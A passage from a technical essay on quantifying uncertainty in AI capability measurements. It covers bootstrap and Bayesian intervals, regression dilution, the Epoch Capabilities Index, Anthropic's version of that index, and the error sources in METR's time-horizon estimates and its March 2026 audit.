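The layers resampled must also match the target quantity. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the analyst should keep every item and resample only the runs. For generalized accuracy the analyst should resample only the items, because the differences between item averages already include the random variation between runs. In the example of 200 items with five runs each, resampling items alone gives the correct 2.4 points, while resampling items and then runs gives 2.7. The GUM warns against this kind of double counting, though here the excess is small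 and makes the estimate more cautious.

With few families, the bootstrap instead makes the standard error too small, by about 11% on average when there are five, because the redrawn sets vary less than new samples of families would. Like the conventional interval, the bootstrap interval has zero width after a perfect score.

The bootstrap also fails for records, such as the best score by a certain date. Zhu encountered this problem with the lowest market price each month. Resampling the listings can omit the cheapest one but can never produce a cheaper one. Zhu gave no bootstrap interval for the lowest price.

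Taking the maximum of several noisy scores biases the result upward, even without resampling. In a pilot study that tested AI applications with scripted prompts, adversarial testers and ordinary users, NIST (2025) combined many ratings into one risk score per application. In each of its three worked examples, the overall score equals the highest score from the three kinds of test. If all three kinds had a true score of 3 and a standard error of 1, the highest would average about 3.85, so noise alone would make the application look riskier. NIST says it is still developing a way to propagate measurement uncertainty into this score.

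### Bayesian posterior draws

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the test, and combines it with the results to give a posterior distribution. Software draws several thousand sets of values from the posterior. The analyst calculates the quantity of interest once for each set, and the middle 95% of the answers form a 95% interval. Each set contains a value for every unknown, so the calculation accounts for correlated errors without the analyst having to supply covariances.

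AISI's version is a software package and method that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. An agent's attempt at a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, so such small samples are common. HiBayES fits a multilevel statistical model, in which items belong to subdomains and subdomains to domains such as coding or reasoning. Each group's estimate moves some way towards the average of related groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the simplest case the weight on the group's own results is

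λ = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error of the group's own estimate and τ is the spread of the true values across groups. A group with few results has a large s, so it borrows heavily from the others.

The benefit doesn't show in the paper's first demonstration, which has plenty of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of 1,257 coding items (95% posterior interval 44% to 49%) and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items (83% to 85%). Conventional standard errors, multiplied by 1.96, give almost exactly the same ranges. Luettgau and colleagues say the conventional errors are much narrower than the posterior intervals, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval.

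The method needs most care when there are few results, because the prior then has more influence on the estimate. In the demonstration, the prior for τ, the spread between domains, is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale. Suppose that a domain has ten attempts, five of them successful, so that s is 0.63. If τ were 0.1, the domain's own results would have a weight of only about 2%, and the estimate would be close to the average of the other domains. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by saying that a stated prior is open to criticism. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the data, to check that the simulated results are plausible.

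The assumed distribution of results must also fit the data. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, AI models tended to either pass or fail every attempt at a given task. HiBayES therefore gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution that can concentrate near zero and one. The program that draws the samples can also fail, because it moves through the possible values step by step and may miss some. Luettgau and colleagues run it from four separate starting points and check that the results agree.

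Their rule for comparing two AI models is weaker than the rest of the method. It treats the two as equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A model with 3 successes in 10 attempts has an interval of about 11% to 61%, so the rule would treat it as equivalent both to a model that reliably scores 20% and to one that reliably scores 55%. Subtracting one model's success rate from the other's in each posterior draw gives an interval for the difference, which would be wide with so few attempts.

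Posterior draws can also be badly calibrated, so that the stated probabilities don't match how often things happen. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) approximates the posterior with a bell curve around the best-fitting values. The underlying equation subtracts an item's difficulty from an AI model's ability and multiplies the result by the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When difficulty and discrimination were drawn together, the predicted success rates were off by 18 to 26 points on average, and ten times more data did not help. Holding discrimination fixed reduced the error to about 8 points, but the intervals then leave out uncertainty in discrimination.

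With this repaired posterior, Mandujano Reyes could separate only 2 of the 66 pairs among 12 AI models. Much of the overlap between the models' ability intervals may come from the approximation. The data covered 29,309 items, enough to bring the sampling error of an accuracy score below a third of a percentage point if the items are independent. The paper checks predictions of single answers, but this would not show whether the ability intervals are too wide.

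Analysts without a Bayesian fit can draw each input from a distribution around its published estimate. A supplement to the GUM, ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), describes this Monte Carlo method, which works for any formula with a single result. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used it to test how robust its conclusions were. It redrew each AI model's capability index 100 times using the index's standard error and repeated the analysis each time. Metrics that it had classed as rising with capability kept that classification in about 91% of the draws. However, redrawing each AI model's index separately leaves out the errors that the models share.

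### When estimates become data for a second regression

The line in the worked prediction came from nine older AI models, and the calculation treated their abilities as exact even though they were estimates too. Using estimates in a second regression this way causes two separate problems.

The fitted slope comes out too flat, an effect called regression dilution or attenuation. Random errors spread the measured abilities further apart than the true ones, while the time horizons stay where they are. In the simplest case

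fitted slope ≈ true slope × λ,

where λ is the same ratio as in partial pooling, with τ² now the variance of the true abilities and s² the variance of their errors. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) gives an example in which the true slope is 2. If the errors had the same variance as the true values, a regression would find a slope of 1.

In the worked prediction, the nine measured abilities have a variance of 0.125. If each has a standard error of 0.10, λ is 0.92, the corrected slope is 1.63 instead of 1.5, and the prediction rises from 4 hours to 4.8. With standard errors of 0.20, the prediction would rise to 10.8 hours. Running the new AI model more times would not reveal this error, because the error is in the data on the old models.

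The slope doesn't always need correcting for dilution. The flatter line gives the best linear prediction for another AI model from the same group, tested with the same precision, because that model's measured ability also exaggerates its distance from the average. But a new AI model four standard deviations above the group can hardly be treated as another member of it, so the case for correcting the slope is strong.

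The second fault is that the interval is too narrow, because all the abilities depend on the same estimated item difficulties and the second regression treats those as known. The GUM notes that a random error in one measurement can become systematic in another that uses the result. In 1985 the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel published a correction for such two-step estimates. Their correction applies the law of propagation in matrix form. It takes the variance from the second step and adds the variance of the first-step estimates, weighted by how strongly the second step responds to them, with a covariance term if both steps use the same data.

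Error in the inputs can bias a regression slope toward zero, and widening the interval does not correct that bias. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of input error. If the inputs depend on a common parameter estimated in the first step, the second-step estimate stays centred on the true value but varies more than its standard error suggests. If each input has a substantial error of its own, the usual interval can have the right width but be centred on the wrong value. Capability scores have both problems, because each AI model's score has its own random error and all the scores depend on the same benchmark. *Two-step estimation of latent trait models* (2023) uses simulation to test an interval that counts only the second step's variance, generating data with a known slope and recording how often the interval contains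 it.

Several corrections deal with dilution:

- **Regression calibration** replaces each estimate with the expected true value, by moving it towards the group average with weight λ on the estimate. It assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome.
- **Plausible values** are several random draws of each ability from its posterior. The analyst runs the regression once per set of draws and combines the results by Rubin's rules: the total variance is the average variance within the regressions plus (1 + 1/L) times the variance between their estimates, for L sets. The draws must take the outcome variable into account, or they dilute the slope themselves.
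- **Split halves** give two ability estimates from two halves of the items, and the analyst uses one as an instrument for the other, which removes the part of the error that the halves don't share. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) shows that the standard version overshoots for abilities, because rescaling each half to unit variance shrinks the true differences. If the halves have a correlation of 0.8, an ordinary regression finds 89% of the true slope and the standard correction 112%.
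- **Joint estimation** fits the abilities and the second regression together, so that no estimate passes between them as if it were exact. A mistake in either equation can then distort both.

The choice between them can change the answer considerably. Zhu estimated abilities for 782 AI models and regressed the logarithm of price on ability to find how fast the price of a given level of capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. The standard errors of the abilities ranged from 0.03 to 3.3. Zhu repeated the analysis without six benchmarks on which AI models from different release years performed differently than their ability would predict, a possible sign that test questions had leaked into training data.

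| Treatment of ability | Yearly fall in log price, all benchmarks (95% interval) | Without the six suspect benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

A fall of 0.51 is equivalent to about 40% a year, and a fall of 0.89 to about 59%. Zhu drew the plausible values from benchmark scores alone, without using the prices. This reduced the slope of price on ability to 0.61 times the slope found with the point estimates. The calibrated intervals include only the uncertainty from sampling prices, because Zhu calibrated the abilities once and did not repeat the calibration in the bootstrap.

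By the simple formula, treating estimates as exact should give the flattest of the three slopes, but here it gives the steepest. This may be because the calibration pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for AI models that entered the market in the same month. That puts more weight on comparisons between months, and over the period ability rose a great deal while average prices hardly changed. Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is correct.

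Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the AI models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them, which determine the slope. With the estimates treated as exact, the yearly fall shrank from 0.89 to 0.38, which is outside the original interval. None of the corrections for random error would have produced that shift, because the error came from the choice of benchmarks in the first step.

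## One capability score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't measure the capability of AI models that fail or pass nearly all of its items. An index built from many benchmarks of different difficulty covers a wider range of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and applies it to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. By September 2026 the index covered 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

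### Fitting the index

The method uses an equation from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a difficulty of 145.4 for both ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

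The analyst can't observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so they search for the values that together best reproduce the whole table of scores. Most of that table can be empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of AI model and benchmark. An AI model that scores 48% on ARC-AGI has a capability of about 145, and one that scores 59% on WeirdML has a capability of about 150. The second ranks higher even if the two have no benchmark in common, because other AI models have scores on both benchmarks, which lets the analyst estimate their relative difficulty. This assumes that whether a score is missing is unrelated to how well the AI model would have scored.

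The equation does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no expected score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which is 24 points above GPT-5 and slightly more than the distance between the two anchors. Because all the values are estimated together, adding a benchmark can also change the value of an AI model whose own results have not changed, as Epoch AI warns.

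### What Epoch's interval covers

The original error bars were not tied to a probability. To set them, Ho and colleagues moved one AI model's capability away from its best-fit value until the loss, which measures the misfit between predicted and actual scores, rose by 5%. In ordinary least-squares theory, moving one parameter by one standard error while holding the others fixed raises the loss by about 1/1,071, where 1,071 is the number of scores minus the number of fitted parameters. A 5% rise would correspond to about seven standard errors. Bars defined this way also widen as the data set grows, even if the new data are about other AI models.

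Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates", according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The published value is the mean of the posterior draws, with a 90% interval that runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Widening this interval by about a fifth makes it comparable with a 95% interval.

In this fit, each benchmark has its own noise level, which Epoch estimates from how far actual scores scatter around the curve. The noise therefore includes luck in the items and runs, differences in how people ran the test, and the particular strengths of individual AI models. In that respect, the interval covers more than a standard error calculated from items would. The fit does not use item-level error, so an average over 16,000 questions enters as one number, just as an average over fifty does.

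The interval also covers less uncertainty because the fit treats the noise on different benchmarks as independent. An AI model that is unusually good at coding will beat its expected score on most coding benchmarks at once. If its deviations on five of them have a correlation of 0.5, the five carry as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that their own method has a related flaw, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. In the Bayesian fit, such a split should also narrow the interval, although it adds no data.

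GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch rescales every posterior draw to put it at 150, not because its capability is known exactly. The rescaling moves the uncertainty into the other AI models' values. If the distance between the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, is uncertain by 5%, this alone gives an AI model at 174 an error of 2.2 points, which is 5% of its 44-point distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other AI models near the top share nearly the same error, so their intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is clear. An analyst comparing two of them should therefore subtract their values within each draw.

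### Why the strongest AI models are hardest to place

A benchmark works like a sensor that responds only within a certain range. Far below its difficulty every AI model scores near zero, and far above it every AI model scores near 100%. The delta method divides the error in the score by the steepness of the curve, here α × p(1 − p), where p is the expected score. In Epoch's fit the noise in the score is 2σ√(p(1 − p)), with σ its size at a score of 50%, so

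error in capability = 2σ / (α√(p(1 − p))).

The table applies the formula to ARC-AGI and WeirdML with σ set to 10 percentage points, the centre of Epoch's prior for a typical benchmark. The actual noise on these two benchmarks may differ.

| Capability | ARC-AGI, expected score | Error in capability | WeirdML, expected score | Error in capability | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 48% | 1.9 | 49% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
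| 155 | 88% | 3.0 | 68% | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 165 | 98% | 7.6 | 83% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 175 | 99.8% | 21 | 91% | 8.9 | 8.2 |

At a capability of 145, nearly all the information comes from the steep benchmark. By 165 the shallow one gives more information, and by 175 the combined error has grown more than fourfold. The last row is rough because the delta method is unreliable so close to a ceiling. Adding more tests of the same difficulty is an inefficient way to reduce the error. At a capability of 175, it would take about 125 benchmarks like ARC-AGI to match one equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 175.

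Anthropic ran into this shortage in April 2026 when it fitted its own version of the index. Most of its benchmarks were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and few were close enough to that level to give a precise score. Anthropic says this is why the model's score is more uncertain.

Near the ceiling, the capability estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-back scores about as well as the S-curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). But on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 97% puts an AI model 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty under the S-curve and only 9 points above it under a straight line that is equally steep in the middle. A full refit would change the slopes and probably remove some of that gap, but an interval calculated under the S-curve doesn't account for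 any of it.

The beta distribution in Epoch AI's fit cannot produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first clips them to 0.1% or 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. In a calculation for one benchmark with 10 points of noise, a score clipped to 99.9% fits best with an expected score of 98.8%, and a score clipped to 99.99% fits best with 99.3%. At ARC-AGI's slope, the second choice puts the AI model about 2 points higher on the index's scale. Epoch includes an AI model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which limits how far one perfect score can move the result.

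Most AI models score close to zero on new, hard benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method therefore overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. If so, it would also overestimate the capability of the first models that do well on them, until more results come in.

### The error bars on Anthropic's version

Anthropic calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It draws on about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To get error bars, Anthropic refitted the whole index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the middle 95% of the results.

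A range built this way is too narrow to serve as a 95% confidence interval that accounts for the choice of benchmarks. Each refit uses most of the full set, so the refits resemble one another more than refits to fresh sets of benchmarks would. By the finite-population formula from survey statistics, the spread of averages over 80% of the benchmarks is √(1 − 0.8) / √0.8 = 0.5 times the standard error of the full average. Suppose 25 benchmarks each give a capability estimate for an AI model, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average has a standard error of 2 points, but averages over 20 benchmarks drawn from the 25 have a spread of only 1 point.

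The delete-d jackknife corrects for this by repeating a calculation with d of the n observations left out and multiplying the spread of the results by √((n − d)/d). Leaving out 20% gives a factor of √(0.8/0.2) = 2. Leaving out half gives a factor of 1, which means no correction, and an ordinary bootstrap needs almost none. Anthropic describes its bars as percentiles of the refits and mentions no rescaling. If that description is complete, the bars should be about twice as wide.

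The factor of two comes from sampling theory, not from Anthropic, and it holds only under two conditions. The first is that the capability estimate behaves roughly like an average over benchmarks. This is least likely for the strongest AI model. If three hard benchmarks largely determine its score, about half the refits include all three (0.8³ = 0.51) and the rest omit at least one, so the estimates may form separate clusters that no single factor can correct.

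The second condition is that the benchmarks stand for a wider population of possible benchmarks. If the target is the AI model's position on exactly this set, dropping some of them says nothing about the error, and neither the original bars nor the doubled ones are the right interval. Anthropic's own use points to the wider target, since it reads the AECI as a measure of its AI models' general progress and names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. The correction therefore seems appropriate to me-

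Even doubled error bars would leave out some errors. With only 100 refits, each end of the range depends on the two or three most extreme results, so it is uncertain by about 14% of its distance from the middle. Benchmarks from the same family also tend to move together, and dropping them one at a time understates that effect. Anthropic did remove whole families, but in a separate check of how stable the AECI's trend is. It also calls the link between its internal results and the public ones sparse, since few models and tests appear in both. An error in that link would shift the scores of Anthropic's models up or down together relative to everyone else's.

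### Whether one number is enough

All these intervals depend on the assumption that an AI model has a single capability. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and say that it is false. Their equation fits most well-covered benchmarks, with an average R² of 0.81 for those with more than 40 scores. But it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, its predictions were too high for several Claude models and too low for Google's Gemini models.

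In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) checked the assumption with two tests he had specified in advance. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 AI model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks (one model at two effort settings counts as two configurations). Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or work with tools.

In the structural test, those four did not form a factor of their own (a common source of variation separate from general capability). The average correlation between two benchmarks' scores was 0.79, and only one factor was stronger than those in random data.

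The predictive test hid one of the four benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once with a single factor and once with three. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The scores had a variance of about 1, so the improvement is less than 4% of the variance. Three factors predicted better than one with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

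The two results are compatible, because one factor can account for most of the differences between AI models and still miss a little variation that helps predict particular scores. The number of factors an analyst finds also depends on the rule for keeping them, and it ranges from one to eight in the studies Zhu reviews.

The source of the strong general factor matters more for the ECI. Release date explained half of the factor's variance (R² = 0.505), and adjusting every score for release date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A single number should therefore work better for comparing AI models released two years apart than for comparing two released in the same month, which may differ mainly in what each does best.

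Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate capability scores for individual fields. For a mathematics score, Epoch keeps the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties from the general fit and re-estimates each AI model's capability from the mathematics benchmarks alone. The 90% interval combines about 1,000 posterior draws with ten bootstrap samples of the AI model's results for each draw, so it includes error from both the benchmark parameters and the choice of benchmarks. But a domain score can be based on as few as two benchmarks, and resampling only two makes the standard error from benchmark choice about 29% too small.

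An AI model's general score can have a narrow uncertainty interval and still be only indirect evidence of a particular danger, such as the model's ability to attack computer networks. The general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to calculate a score for that field.

### The choice of benchmarks and the source of scores

If AI models have several capabilities, the index measures a mixture of them that depends on which benchmarks it contains. For example, a model that would score 160 on coding alone and 150 on mathematics alone gets 155 if the two are weighted equally, and 158 if coding has 80% of the weight. Adding benchmarks in the same proportions narrows the interval around each score but doesn't reduce the 3-point difference between them.

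Selective reporting can shift the score in the same way. Suppose that eight benchmarks each give an estimate of an AI model's capability, scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the developer publishes only the four highest. Their average will be about 3.6 points too high. A 90% interval from four results extends about 4.1 points on either side of the average, whether the developer chose the four highest or picked four at random.

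Epoch reduces this risk by running 13 of its 59 benchmarks itself and taking results for another 32 from outside leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the developer. Results for the other 14 come from developers' reports. Nearly all of these 14 are older tests, such as the MMLU exam questions, so selective reporting probably distorts the early part of the scale more than the current frontier.

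Epoch AI also introduces a shift by taking the highest score on each benchmark when an AI model has results at several effort settings. It does this to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. If four settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would average about 2 points too high. AI models tested at a single setting would not get this upward shift.

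Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers tune their AI models to the benchmarks they report. They estimated capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported and once from ten that none had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on the paper's original scale, where the best AI models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. The result is not evidence of tuning, but with so few benchmarks it is also compatible with an effect twice as large.

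## Task time horizons and what their intervals leave out

Points on a capability index have no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon measures capability in hours of human work, which is much easier to picture. But calculating it requires an extra step, converting how hard a task is for an AI model into how long the task takes a person, which introduces its own errors.

### The curve and the bootstrap

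METR's suite has 228 tasks, broadly related to software, that take people between one second and about 30 hours. Experts attempt a task under timed conditions, and the task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every run either passes or fails.

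METR describes the probability of success with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the task's length, and METR fits h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

The fit looks for the h and β that maximise

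Σ w (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)),

where S is the share of runs that succeeded on a task and w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen closely related tasks therefore have a total weight of 4. Counting every task equally would give them 16, and counting every family equally would give them 1.

METR computes the confidence interval with the layered bootstrap, redrawing families, then tasks, then runs, and each time recomputing the weights and refitting the curve. The interval reflects chance variation in all three layers. METR bootstraps each AI model separately, so overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether two AI models differ. Both attempted the same tasks, and a draw that suits one will often suit the other. An analyst comparing them should fit both curves to each redrawn set of tasks and record the ratio of the two horizons.

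The innermost layer assumes that runs on one task are independent draws. This would fail if chance differences in set-up affected all the runs in a batch. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) compared how often two runs on a task both succeeded when they came from the same batch and from different batches. Across 20 AI models, the rate was 3.7 percentage points lower within batches, with a 95% interval from 18.2 points lower to 8.7 points higher. A shared set-up effect would raise the rate within batches, so the estimate shows no sign of one, but the interval is too wide to rule out a fairly large effect.

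### Why the 80% horizon depends on the slope

Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, the bracket is 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows how the 80% horizon varies with the slope for an AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Slope | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 20% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
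| 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 12 hours | 121 hours |
| 0.9 | 2.6 hours | 12 hours | 56 hours |

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80% success, which implies a slope close to 0.6.

By the delta method, an error in the slope β changes the logarithm of the 80% horizon by 1.386/β² times the error. At a slope of 0.6 this factor is 3.9, so increasing the slope by 0.05 raises the 80% horizon by about a fifth, even if h is exactly right. Errors in h and β are also correlated, which the bootstrap accounts for by refitting both together.

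A curve with two parameters can't fit high and low success rates separately. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the limits of the measure that an AI model that gets better at the tasks it solves a fifth of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. METR would prefer a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. It had not used one partly because the 80% horizon began as "kind of an afterthought" and partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand.

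In February, Jonas Moss made a much stronger complaint in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), whose full title describes the 80% horizons as "an order of magnitude off". None of the alternative curves that METR tried a month later moved them by more than a factor of two. The choice of definition can make a larger difference. METR's 80% horizon is the length at which an AI model solves 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard. It could also reasonably be defined as the length at which the model has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty. Suppose the slope is 1.5 for tasks of typical difficulty, and averaging over easier and harder tasks flattens it to 0.6. If the 50% horizon is h, which is about the same on both definitions, the 80% horizon is h/10 on METR's definition and h/2.5 on the other. Anyone reporting an 80% horizon should state which definition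 they used.

### METR's audit of March 2026

METR published an audit of its own method in March 2026, after finding a mistake in it. The table gives the main sources of error for recent AI models.

| Source of error | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | not given separately | yes |
| Shape of the curve | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% | no |
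| Leaving out public tasks | mostly within 5–10%, Opus 4.6 down 40% | larger changes, often down | no |
| Noise in human times | down by perhaps 30% (0% to 60%) | up by perhaps 20% (0% to 50%) | no |

METR considers the selection of tasks the most important of these. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little data to limit how high the estimate could go. David Rein of METR insisted that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

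Small task counts were a problem before that, too. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the older suite that took between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the AI models of 2025. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR reports significantly tighter intervals for recent AI models as a result.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. These failures have a large effect on the fit, which maximizes log-likelihood. Predicting 99.9% where the AI model succeeds 90% of the time lowers the log-likelihood 18 times as much as predicting 50% where it succeeds 40% of the time. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, which changes the estimate for tasks many hours long.

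Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI model's results fix its success rate at 65% on four-hour tasks. If the curve through that point has a slope of 0.9, the 80% horizon is 1.7 hours and the 50% horizon is 8.0 hours. Lowering the slope to 0.6 shortens the 80% horizon to 1.1 hours and lengthens the 50% horizon to 11.2 hours.

As a test, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results are strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

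METR then fitted eleven alternatives. Some capped the success rate at 99.5% or used a curve that approaches 100% more slowly, and others averaged over neighbouring tasks instead of assuming a fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. To see which predicted best, METR repeatedly hid one task family, fitted each curve to the rest and checked it against the hidden results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes. Several others, including METR's standard curve, did about as well as one another. The data therefore give some reason to prefer the lower figure, though not a strong one.

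The mistake that prompted the audit worked through the slope as well. METR's software had been maximising

10 × Σ w (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)) − β²,

and the last term, a common device called regularization, favours small slopes. The flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models. They lowered those of weak ones, whose results come mostly from tasks longer than their horizon. METR corrected this on 3 March by replacing the 10 with 100,000, which makes the last term negligible. Its bootstrap had repeated the mistake in every draw, so the interval gave no warning of it.

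Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, so AI models may have seen them in training. Removing these tasks changed most 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that reduction came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks that mostly involve optimising code. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully.

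Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the fall only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, the bootstrap already accounts for it, since some resampled suites contain few of these tasks. If the tasks had leaked, the 12-hour estimate would contain a systematic error that resampling could not reveal.

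METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings lie within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Noise in the task lengths flattens the fitted curve through regression dilution, which also flattens a line fitted to uncertain ability scores. The longest recorded task lengths are also likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are usually partly due to error. Both effects raise the estimated 50% horizons of the strongest AI models.

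METR tried to correct for overestimated task lengths by counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours. Recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few large overestimates can't fully explain the long horizons.

### Removing noise by adding more of it

Nobody can take the noise out of the human times, but an analyst can add to it and watch what happens. This is the idea behind simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, which METR applied in four steps:

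1. Estimate the existing noise. The logarithm of a task's length has an error with a standard deviation of 0.78/√n if n people completed the task, and 1.05 if an expert estimated it.
2. Add noise with λ times that variance to the recorded lengths, create 200 noisy data sets at each value of λ, and refit the curve to each.
3. Describe the growth of the horizon with the equation: noisy horizon / observed horizon = e^(kλ).
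4. Set λ to −1, which stands for data with the noise removed, so that the corrected horizon is the observed horizon × e^(−k).

The correction lowers the standard curve's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. The table shows METR's corrected values for four curves. The figures in the first column, except 11 h 59 min, are back-calculated from METR's percentage changes.

| Curve | As fitted | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
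|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull survival curve | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The corrected horizons lie much closer together than the original ones, but the correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the results for Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The corrected horizon is also extrapolated, because every data set has a λ of zero or more and the estimate is for λ = −1. METR warns readers not to rely too heavily on these numbers.

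The audit correctly concludes that reasonable alternatives mostly lower recent 50% horizons but leave them inside the published intervals. For Opus 4.6, this is less reassuring than it sounds. The published interval of 5 to 66 hours describes sampling error around an estimate of 12 hours. If noise has inflated that estimate and the correct one is 7 hours 38 minutes, an interval of the same relative width would run from about 3 to 42 hours. Applying the noise correction and using only private tasks lowers the estimate further, to between 5 and 6 hours under all four curves, at the bottom of the published interval.

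### Refitting the curve and recounting the human attempts

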